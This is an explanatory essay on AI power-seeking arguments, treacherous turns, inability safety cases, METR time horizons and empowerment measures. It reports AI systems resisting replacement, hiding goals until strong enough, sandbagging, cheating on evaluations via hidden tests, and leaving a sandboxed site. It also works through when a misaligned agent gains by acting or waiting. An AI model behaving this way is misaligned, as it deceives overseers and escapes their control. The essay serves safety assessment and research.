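His main target is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They considered the ways of swapping an agent's rewards between different states of the world. Most of the resulting reward functions favour keeping options open. Because being shut down closes off every option, most of them also favour avoiding shutdown.

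Thorstad objects that we can't learn much about a real agent from such swaps. Suppose he values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Similarly, a system's training makes some values much more likely than others.

He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. So either adding a Dreamland is an easy way to make agents harmless, or counting options is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

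Thorstad sees some evidence of restraint in language models. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) reports a result by Gallow that if we assume little about how designers build a system, only a few aims are convergent: preserving options, preserving current goals and leaving less to chance. The first and third seem to count against a risky attempt by a weak agent to take resources. If the attempt failed, operators might shut the agent down, which would remove its options, and an attempt that is unlikely to succeed leaves much to chance.

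The best reply to Thorstad comes from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem, which covers agents that do care about what they would damage. Suppose an agent has a scruple against stealing that lowers the value of any grab by *s*, whether or not it succeeds. The threshold becomes (*c* + *s* − *L*)/(*V* − *L*). With *c* = 10, *L* = 0 and a prize *V* of 1,000, a scruple of 90 raises the threshold from 1 to 10 per cent. A scruple of 990 rules out the grab, but a larger prize could make it worthwhile again. A scruple has to grow with the prize or be absolute to deter an agent whatever the prize.

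Thorstad's answer, from an earlier paper, is that results like the third theorem depend on how an agent weighs one value against another, and that instrumental convergence adds little. That seems right, but the disagreement is then about how strong a trained system's scruples are. The theorems can't settle that, and neither can GPT-4o's answer, because a model may give the right moral reasons in conversation and still act differently when it has tools and a task to finish.

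Tarsney's second reply is that if people know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, the agent is no more likely to dislike power than to like it, so agents could still lean towards power on balance. This reply is less convincing for systems trained to respect limits.

Thorstad is most persuasive about catastrophic goal pursuit, but a weak agent can cause harm without pursuing power that far. He accepts that most people sometimes pursue money, and an agent with a similarly moderate interest in resources might still take a password or overspend a budget. In an earlier paper, he also objects that many arguments describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand why they shouldn't. That objection is weaker against worries about weak agents, because they may in fact lack such understanding.

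### The treacherous turn

An agent that complies only because its chance of success is below a threshold can suddenly change its behaviour as it becomes more capable, even if its goal stays the same. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this a *treacherous turn*. The agent cooperates while it is weak, then begins to act on its own goal without warning once it is strong enough.

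In Bostrom's scenario, early AI systems cause occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic. Smarter systems have fewer accidents, so people conclude that greater intelligence makes AI safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in an isolated environment. It behaves well, and its behavior improves as they make it more intelligent, so they release it. The trend misleads them because greater intelligence makes a weak system safer but a strong one more dangerous.

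*Treacherous Turn*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, explains the change in an agent's behaviour partly through trade. Below a certain level of capability, an agent may gain more by cooperating and trading with others, whereas above it the agent can take what it wants by force. For example, suppose an agent expects to gain from seizing resources only if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. Developers test three successive versions, whose chances are 2, 5 and 9 per cent, and all three comply. A fourth version has the same goal but an 11 per cent chance, so it attempts the seizure, and the earlier tests gave the developers no warning of this.

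Good conduct is weak evidence that an agent is harmless if an agent with a harmful goal would probably have behaved well too. Suppose developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent has a harmful goal, and that such an agent would pass a test 98 per cent of the time. If a harmless agent always passes, a pass lowers the probability only to 9.8 per cent. If a harmful agent would pass only half the time, a pass lowers it to about 5 per cent. Tests are therefore more informative when a harmful agent would have a reason to fail them, such as believing it could get away with a theft.

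An agent can deliberately hide its goal only if it understands that people would stop it now and that it may have a better chance later. This is close to what Carlsmith means by strategic awareness. When a simple program without this understanding behaves well, it isn't doing so as part of a plan, so its record is a better guide to how it will behave in similar conditions.

But a treacherous turn can happen without deception. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first, it can do this only by giving useful answers and making money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more effective. Its earlier good behaviour was a sincere attempt to achieve the goal, and changed only because the agent found a better method. Pan and colleagues' experiments with a simulated highway show a small example of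 the same problem, in which larger networks found an exploit that smaller ones had missed.

### The case for acting early

Waiting is worthwhile only if the agent, or something that shares its goal, will still be around when a better opportunity comes. *Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, an essay by yrimon, argues that this condition might not hold for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that falls well short of superintelligence. Such a system might expect its developers to replace it with a stronger one with different goals. If it doesn't know how to give its successor the same goals, it has reason to fear the successor. It might then make desperate attempts to stop the replacement, even if they are unlikely to work. In one example, a model tries to persuade all its users to ask their politicians to block the next version.

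Both arguments can be right, depending on what the agent expects. Suppose an agent values resources in proportion to their amount. It has a 5 per cent chance of taking 1,000 units this year and gets nothing if it fails, so trying now is worth 50 units on average. If it complies, it gets 10 units this year, and if it is still running next year, it can make an attempt with a 30 per cent chance of success, worth 300 units on average. Waiting is therefore worth 280 units if the agent has a 90 per cent chance of still running, so it waits, but only 40 if that chance is 10 per cent, so it acts now. Acting now is the better choice when the chance is below about 13 per cent.

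Extreme weakness can still prevent an early attempt. If the agent's chance of success this year is 0.5 per cent instead of 5 per cent, trying has an expected value of only 5, and complying is better even if its developers are certain to replace it next year. The essay seems to allow for this when it says that an AGI "that can't get away with anything won't try", although that is in some tension with its prediction of attempts that are unlikely to succeed. But if developers will switch the agent off before it gains anything by complying, and failure would leave it no worse off, any chance of success is worth taking.

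Replacement matters less to an agent that expects its successor to share its goal. Bostrom argues that such an agent might be indifferent to its own termination, and might even malfunction in a way that leads the engineers who examine it afterwards to trust the next system more. An agent that can achieve its goal before it is replaced also has little reason to care about its successor. The case for early action therefore applies mainly to agents with long-term goals that they don't expect their successors to share.

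The essay gives some reasons to doubt that such agents will appear soon. Its author distinguishes pursuing a goal within a single session from pursuing one across all of a model's sessions and users, and sees no particular reason to expect AI systems to acquire the second kind of goal quickly, though shared memory, learning during use and training on longer tasks would make it more likely. One commenter doubts that an AI system would refuse to help with further capability research merely because it was unsure of keeping its goals. An assistant trained to pursue local goals might improve itself without ever solving the problem of how to preserve them. The objection is reasonable because the argument for early action requires the agent to care about what happens after its current task.

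The two arguments also imply different amounts of warning. If harmful agents wait, there may be few warnings before one succeeds. If some act early, people should see clumsy attempts that fail, and the essay says that a model campaigning against its own replacement should be treated as a fire alarm. A failed attempt would not by itself prove that an agent was trying to protect a long-term goal, because the agent might have been confused or misjudged its chances. An absence of attempts would not show that agents are harmless either, since they might be waiting or might see no attempt worth making.

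## Measuring capability and arguing from inability

Developers don't have to know why an agent behaves well if they can show that it could not cause the harm even if it tried. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) explain how to make this inability argument. It is one of four kinds of argument they think could be used in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed explanation of why a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe where its developers intend to use it. The nuclear power, aviation and rail industries already use safety cases.

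Clymer and colleagues explain the four kinds of safety argument with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who can't walk yet (inability), if the robber is in jail (control), if the robber doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or if a credible security firm vouches for the arrangements (deference). Only inability keeps the diamond safe wherever the robber is and whatever the robber wants. An inability argument must therefore cover every setting a system might realistically end up in, including an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power.

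### The steps of the argument

The argument starts from an unacceptable outcome and the routes that lead to it. A *red team*, a group that thinks like an attacker, lists the strategies that a user or the system itself could follow if all restrictions were removed. In one of Clymer and colleagues' examples, the outcome is that AI systems gain destructive power on their own, and the route is that they earn money on the internet and copy themselves until they have large funds.

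Testing the strategy for real would be dangerous, so the red team chooses proxy tasks. A good proxy task is one that a system must be able to do to carry out the strategy. One example is using a web browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Even if a system can open the account, it might fail at everything that comes after. If it can't, it won't earn money through Mechanical Turk, but it might earn money some other way, so the red team also has to consider the alternatives.

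Next, the developers try to get the system to succeed by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further, on recordings of red-team members doing the task themselves. If it still fails, that is fairly strong evidence that it lacks the ability. Clymer and colleagues consider failure after reinforcement learning weaker evidence, because that method only strengthens successful behaviour that the system already happens to produce. Failure after fine-tuning can also mislead, because the examples may be too few or too similar, the training may go wrong, or the system may be able to do the task by a method that no human demonstrated.

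An argument from inability also requires the system to remain unable to cause the harm for as long as it is in use. A model that couldn't help make a biological weapon might work out the missing steps after further training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. If its developers publish the weights, anybody can train it to do more. Developers can forecast abilities from the computing power used in training, or keep testing after release, but later testing helps only if they still control the weights and can withdraw the system.

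Finally, the red team must be about as good at finding strategies as the people or systems it is guarding against. It will not find every strategy, and it is unlikely to find the best harness for each task. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose a margin of safety. Developers also test easier versions of the proxy task, and if the system can do only the easiest, a moderately better harness probably won't make it dangerous. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose text often became incoherent, has such a margin.

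Clymer and colleagues rate arguments from inability as practical and potentially strong, but they expect these arguments to stop working as systems become more useful. A system that could do half of all intellectual work in a large economy, measured by economic value, could probably also run a profitable online business and pay for its own servers. Developers are trying to build systems that can do that much work, and if they succeed, they will probably no longer be able to argue from inability.

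### A template for cyber attacks

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply the argument from inability to one danger, cyberattacks. They wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Their top claim is that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and they break it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test.

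The template first divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. Nobody can list attacks that have never happened, so for novel attacks the template relies on watching for them after release, revising the safety case when one appears, and being ready to take the model offline. This part is not an argument from inability. Goemans and colleagues identify two *defeaters* for it, their term for reasons a claim might fail: harm may come faster than monitoring can catch it, and a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

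For conventional attacks, they describe *risk models*, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Developers need to test at least the easiest risk models, because an AI model that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with sophisticated ones. This is sensible as long as tasks that are harder for people are also harder for AI models, which is not always true.

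The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. Each exercise requires the solver to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string of characters, so scoring is automatic. To set the pass mark, evaluators measure how well non-experts and "cybersecurity apprentices", the next tier up, do using only internet search. The claim fails if non-experts reach the apprentices' level with the model's help.

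In a hypothetical example, non-experts might solve 10 per cent of the exercises and apprentices 40 per cent. If non-experts solve 25 per cent with the model's help, the claim holds. But some attackers will know enough to build an agent around the model, and that agent may do better than a person chatting with the model. Goemans and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test the model both as an automated agent and with human volunteers. If the agent solves 45 per cent, the claim fails regardless of the volunteers' score.

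### Which premise carries the most weight

Goemans and colleagues don't rank their premises, and in one sense nobody could, because the conclusion needs all of them. But some are much easier to check than others. Evaluators can repeat a test run, and an outsider can review the records, but repeating the tests doesn't show whether they are a fair stand-in for a power company's network. The premise that the proxy tasks are adequate therefore matters most, since even flawless testing will give the wrong answer if that premise is false.

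Confidence in that premise comes mainly from experts, who can estimate how well a given kind of attacker would do on the exercises, and from experiments with people, which can show whether the scores separate those whose real skills differ. Goemans and colleagues also suggest checking whether anyone can predict from the results how a model will do in untested conditions. They admit that volunteers in a study may be less determined than real attackers, and that a developer eager to release a product has an incentive to choose tasks on which its model does badly. Adding up scores may also miss dangers that arise when several modest skills are combined. The template also includes the unsupported assumption that evaluators have considered every aspect of the proxy tasks that matters.

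Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in a small fragment of the same template, with seven components. To be 95 per cent confident in the fragment's conclusion, a developer would have to be 99.3 per cent confident in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 95 per cent confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion drops to 70 per cent. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and all necessary. Several separate lines of support for the same claim could give higher confidence, but a complete safety case would have many more than seven components.

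Barrett and colleagues also estimated how likely each defeater is to hold. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulate a panel of 50 experts over several rounds, a method that had done reasonably well when they tested it on 100 forecasting questions. The simulated panel estimated a 66 per cent chance that evaluators choose tasks under commercial pressure and a 68 per cent chance that combined scores miss real abilities. Seven of the eight estimates fell between 62 and 73 per cent, so they barely distinguish one defeater from another. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to deal with most of the defeaters by improving the safety case. A language model's estimate is weak evidence about a defeater, so these results are less useful than the calculation with seven components.

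AISI's summary, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, gives a simpler rule. Confidence in the argument should fall as a model's results approach the threshold, because small doubts about the tasks, the threshold or the testing then begin to matter. If the pass mark was set at 40 per cent but should have been 20, a model that solves 2 per cent of the exercises is probably still safe, but one that solves 35 per cent is not.

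### Why a test score is a lower bound

A model that completes a task without cheating has shown that it can do the task, but one that fails might have succeeded with clearer instructions, a better tool or more attempts. A score is therefore a lower bound on capability, while an argument that the model can't do something requires an upper bound.

Evaluators try to close the gap through elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. In the thorough version that Goemans and colleagues describe, evaluators refine the instructions, build a harness with tools such as a web browser, and fine-tune the model on relevant examples. They practise on a separate set of tasks and stop only when the model no longer fails for silly reasons and further effort brings little improvement. How much elicitation they need depends on the attacker in the risk model. A government may have a private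 collection of software weaknesses and could train a model on it, which no outside evaluator can replicate.

Evaluators usually have much less time than users, who may spend months finding out what a model can do. METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days. METR called the evaluation preliminary, and its purpose was to judge whether the model would speed up AI research.

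A model may also underperform on purpose, if it can tell that it is being tested and would gain by seeming weak.

The harness can greatly change a model's score. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long task. Anyone who had seen only the first score would have underestimated what the model could do with better software.

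Other comparisons show smaller effects. OSWorld-MCP (Jia et al., 2025) tests agents that operate a desktop computer, with and without extra tools that they can call directly instead of clicking through menus. With a limit of 15 steps, the tools raised the success rate of OpenAI's o3 from 8.3 to 20.4 per cent. With a limit of 50 steps, they raised Claude Sonnet 4's only from 40.1 to 43.3 per cent. METR (2026) compared five models on the same tasks in its old and new software frameworks, and only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old one. Evaluators therefore have to try several harnesses, because they can't apply a standard correction for the one they use.

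Scores can be too high as well as too low. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than with any public model it had run on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model's trial submissions included hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR found that the model's result depended heavily on how evaluators treated such runs.

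If a model gets at files that a programming test's designers meant to hide, that run is a failure for someone who wants to know whether the model can program honestly. Someone arguing that the model can't break into computers should be more reluctant to discard the run, because getting at hidden files is closer to breaking into computers than the official task was.

### How METR measures a time horizon

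A margin of safety is easier to track on a continuous scale than with tasks that a model either passes or fails. The best-known scale is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method and keeps a record of results.

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. It then takes the *geometric mean* of the successful attempts, which is less sensitive to one very slow person than an ordinary average. If two people take two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours. These people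 are new to the task, so someone who already knew the code would probably be faster. The figure describes the task's difficulty, not how long the agent works on it, and agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete.

METR then runs each agent six times on every task and checks the runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped line that gives the chance of success for each length of task. It can be written as

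*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes 80 per cent, and it is always shorter. If *k* = 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if *k* = 2, it is half.

The difference between the two horizons can be large. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its record, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, objected to the excitement that followed. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that 50% is a low bar and that reliability has always been the main weakness of these systems.

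Marcus is right about most work, because a company can't use an accountant who gets half the accounts wrong. But an attacker may need to succeed only once. If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the curve through both of its figures has a *k* of about 0.85 and gives the model a 32% chance of completing a 40-hour task. Five independent attempts would then give an 85% chance of at least one success.

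That second figure is too high, because attempts at the same task are not independent. METR reports that on tasks of between an hour and a half and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repetition helps only with the mixed group, and only if the agent can still try again after failing. A burglar who sets off the alarm on the first try does not get four more, but a program guessing passwords on a badly monitored server might get thousands. Anyone arguing from inability therefore has to say what success rate the harm requires, and 80 per cent may be too high.

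### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The set it released in January 2026 has 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. It also needs both successes and failures to position the curve it fits to a model's results. If a model solves nearly every task, many curves that differ beyond the longest task could fit its results.

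The uncertainty was already large before Mythos Preview. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the specific number literally, partly because human times for the longest tasks are often guesses. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the test no longer sets an upper bound on what such a model can do. The test can still show that one model is better than another, but an argument from inability needs the upper bound.

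Adding longer tasks would help but is slow and expensive. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still growing exponentially.

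The same update found clear weaknesses. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement that a computer can't easily check, and developers find it harder to train models for such work. An argument that a model is unable to cause a harm may therefore hold for longer if the harm requires this kind of judgement than if it requires only good programming.

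Some critics doubt that the time horizon tracks real-world capability well. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people and used tasks that are unlike real work. METR acknowledges that a computer can score all of its tasks, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish a single mistake. Attacks on real organisations tend to differ in all four ways. For example, defenders change access controls, and one careless step can expose the intruder. If METR's tasks are easier than real attacks of the same length, its time horizons overstate the danger, so an inability argument based on them errs on the side of caution.

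OpenAI's own figures give some support to the view that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its internal research tasks unaided. In October 2026, they succeeded at 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Both rates are well below what a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours (success on half of tasks that take a person 16 hours) would suggest. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves a finished model. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these figures to argue that the overstatement is large.

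But research at OpenAI is not a good proxy for an attack either. Much of a company's work depends on knowing its code, staff and plans, and an intruder who wants a password needs less of that knowledge. Neither set of figures can replace tests designed for the particular harm.

### How fast the horizon grows

METR's estimate of growth depends on the starting year. The 50% horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024. The estimate also depends on the tasks. Before METR changed its tasks in January 2026, it put the doubling time since 2023 at 165 days, and it thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months, which is between METR's shorter and longer estimates.

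OpenAI's internal figures allow a rough check on real work. In March 2026, its agents completed 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they completed 35 per cent of tasks twice as long. If the tasks were comparable, the length of task that the agents could complete at a success rate between 23 and 35 per cent more than doubled in seven months. Naam looks at the 80 per cent level instead and finds that growth from June to October was much slower than METR's chart would predict if extrapolated. A doubling time of four months is therefore a reasonable central guess, and eight months is a reasonable guess for slow growth.

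### How long a finding of inability lasts

We can use these estimates to work out roughly how long an inability argument will hold. Suppose a red team concludes that a system could cause some harm only if it could do 40-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. The best measured model, Mythos Preview, manages 3.1 hours at that level. Reaching 40 hours would take log<sub>2</sub>(40/3.1), or about 3.7, doublings. If each doubling takes four months, that would take about 15 months from May 2026, until August 2027. If each takes eight months, it would take about 30 months, until November 2028.

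The table adds METR's fastest estimate and the case where the harm needs only 50% reliability, again taking Mythos Preview's 50% horizon as exactly 16 hours.

| Reliability the harm needs | Doublings to 40 hours | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.7 | 11 months | 15 months | 30 months |
| 50% | 1.3 | 4 months | 5 months | 11 months |

The red team's judgement about how reliable the system must be therefore matters more than the rate of growth. If the team requires 80 per cent reliability when 50 per cent would be enough, it estimates about three times as much time as there really is. Its judgement about task length matters less, because if 20-hour tasks would be enough, the finding expires only one doubling time sooner.

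The example assumes that 3.1 hours is the true figure. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings, almost the whole distance in the example. That interval was for the 50% horizon, where the estimate suffers most when a model has solved nearly all the tasks, while the 80% horizon lies in a range where METR has more tasks. Still, a developer whose margin is about as wide as a known measurement error should not treat August 2027 as a safe date.

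The calculation also assumes that 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons, and that growth continues at a steady rate. METR says that the 80% and 50% trends have been very similar, but a steady rate is less certain. Newsroom America mentions another METR study from November 2026, heavily redacted, according to which AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If that is right and the effect grows, later doublings will come sooner than earlier ones. A new harness could also lengthen the horizon suddenly, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores suggest. METR's record covers public models, and a company may have a better one that it has not released.

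The dates apply to the best model available at the time, not to Mythos Preview. A given model improves only when somebody gives it a better harness or trains it further, so a finding about one model can hold for longer than a general belief that AI systems can't do something. A developer who keeps the weights private can retest the model every few months and withdraw it if the margin shrinks too far. Published weights can't be withdrawn, and as Goemans and colleagues note, the safety case then has to cover a much longer period. It must account for every harness and every round of extra training that anyone may later try on the model.

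The most doubtful assumption is that the length of a task can stand in for the harm. METR uses "task" for a connected piece of work that people could not easily split up and do in parallel, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Many harms consist of short tasks repeated in this way. Sending tailored fraudulent e-mails to 100,000 people would take an enormous amount of human time, but each e-mail takes minutes, and a model with a short horizon can write them all. The Morris worm's break-ins were also short routines, repeated on thousands of machines. A 40-hour threshold would be falsely reassuring about such harms from the start, because a model below the threshold could still cause them.

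A long time horizon can also overstate what a model can do. A model with a 40-hour horizon in programming may still be unable to obtain laboratory materials, win a stranger's trust over several weeks or recognise that a plan has stopped making sense. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. A developer would do better to time people on the steps of the particular attack, test the model on those same steps, and use the general horizon only to judge how soon to test again.

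## Formal measures of an agent's influence

A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, but not how much depends on the result. The same model could do far more damage controlling a power station than controlling a pocket calculator. Several formal measures are meant to quantify this influence. They come closer than any capability score to describing effective reach, but researchers have mostly applied them to small artificial worlds.

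### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed treating an agent's surroundings as a communication channel. The agent sends a signal by choosing an action, and its sensors receive whatever results. *Empowerment* is the capacity of this channel, which is the most information that the agent's actions can carry into a later state:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is the action or sequence of actions, and *S* is what the sensors register afterwards. *I*(*A*; *S*) is their *mutual information*, or how much knowing *S* reduces uncertainty about *A* on average. The maximum is over all the ways of assigning probabilities to the available actions. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

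Suppose an agent has four buttons, two that turn a lamp on and two that turn it off. The lamp shows which pair the agent chose from but not which button it pressed, so the agent's empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 2, or 1 bit. If each button gave the lamp a different colour, the agent's empowerment would be 2 bits.

Unreliable controls reduce empowerment. If the lamp's two-way switch does the opposite of what the agent chose 10 per cent of the time, empowerment is 1 + 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 + 0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9, or about 0.53 bits. At 50 per cent it falls to zero, because the lamp no longer depends on the agent's choice. If the switch always does the opposite, empowerment is one bit again, because the agent can compensate by choosing the other setting.

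Empowerment also depends on how many steps ahead it is measured. In Klyubin and colleagues' test world, an agent on a grid can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring squares. If it can sense its position, its empowerment over one step is log<sub>2</sub> 5, or 2.3 bits. Two steps allow 25 sequences of actions but lead to only 13 different squares, so its empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 13, or 3.7 bits.

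*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses that empowerment measures what an agent could change, whether or not it does. An agent that could press a button but never does has as much empowerment as one that presses it all day. The measure therefore suits safety assessors, who want to know what a system might do as well as what it has done.

Klyubin and colleagues count only effects that the agent can perceive, which makes their measure less useful to an assessor. By this standard, an agent that wipes a backup and never receives confirmation has no influence over the backup. An assessor can avoid this problem by choosing a different sensor. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses the sensor to select which parts of the future state count, so an assessor could select the backup.

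Klyubin and colleagues' agent also chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance, whereas a modern harness shows a model the result of each command before the model writes the next one. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version of the measure in which each action can depend on everything that has happened so far. The two versions can give very different results. Suppose a door opens with one of ten codes, and the correct code changes each time and appears on a screen. An agent that must choose a code before seeing the screen can open the door one time in ten, which gives it about 0.05 bits of influence over the door. An agent that can read the screen first has 1 bit.

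### Estimating empowerment for language models

An exact calculation requires the probability of every later state after every action. This is slow even for robots, and *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) calls the standard algorithm unsuitable for use while a robot is running. Nobody could list all the states for an agent that reads web pages.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) replaces capacity with *effective empowerment*, which uses the actions an agent actually takes instead of the best possible distribution of actions. For each state the agent visits, the method takes the agent's next action and a state some random number of steps later, with nearer states more likely. Effective empowerment is the average amount of information the action gives about the later state, beyond what the current state gives.

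The program EELMA estimates an agent's influence from records of its runs. It converts each piece of text into a short list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation should get similar lists. It then trains networks to pick out the true later state from among states taken from other runs, once using only the current state and once using both the current state and the action. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores.

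Song and colleagues checked the method on two text games small enough for direct calculation, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The rank correlation between the estimates and the directly calculated values was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. On the grid, an agent shut in by fixed boxes scored lowest, one with an open route scored higher, and one that could push the boxes scored highest.

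In both games, agents with higher effective empowerment also did better at reaching their goals. Removing the instruction to reason step by step cut effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent remember its last three steps raised it from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Adding boxes to the grid or disks to the Tower of Hanoi lowered it relative to the theoretical maximum. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family scored higher than smaller ones, but the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families showed no such pattern.

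The link with performance was weaker in more realistic settings. Song and colleagues tested four models on WebArena, a set of imitation websites where agents carry out ordinary tasks. They found correlations between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the four kinds of site, but none on the shopping site. Across all sixteen combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though the best of the simpler measures, the variety of states an agent visited, reached just 0.16. On the imitation of Reddit, OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent of its tasks and GPT-4o-mini 5 per cent, but their effective empowerment was about the same (0.39 and 0.42 bits), so an assessor who relied on this measure alone would have missed the difference in success.

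In a customer-service test of three sizes of Qwen2.5, EELMA gave the larger models higher influence scores on airline tasks, as expected. On retail tasks, where no model completed more than 7 per cent, the smaller models scored higher. They had invented invalid commands, which produced many different error messages, and EELMA counted this variety as influence.

Song and colleagues also treat one Qwen2.5 result on the imitation Reddit as a distortion. In about 40 per cent of its runs, the model left the test site for outside websites, often the real Reddit, which raised its score even though it was failing its tasks. The higher score is misleading as a measure of capability but informative about effective reach, because the agent was acting outside the area its operators had set up for it.

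The measure may be most useful for identifying single actions that widen an agent's reach. In one experiment, the agent had to find a username and password on another page and log in before it could manage an online shop. GPT-4o with a one-step memory did this in 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and invalid attempts scored −0.09. (True mutual information is never negative, so the negative score is an estimation error.) Nobody had specified in advance that passwords matter, so a monitor like EELMA could flag a gain in access that its designers had not thought to list.

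Low effective empowerment is poor evidence that an agent is harmless. If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, knowing the action adds no information beyond the state, so the score is zero by definition. An agent that deleted every database it found would score zero for the deletions. Song and colleagues got varied actions by giving their agents many different goals. An agent that pursues one wrong goal may vary its actions much less, and could score low for that reason.

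### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, the source of the theorem that Thorstad disputes, measure how useful a position is for achieving goals. A goal in their model is a reward attached to each state of the environment. They average the best result that an agent could achieve from its current state over a whole distribution of goals, and call this the state's POWER, in capitals:

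POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

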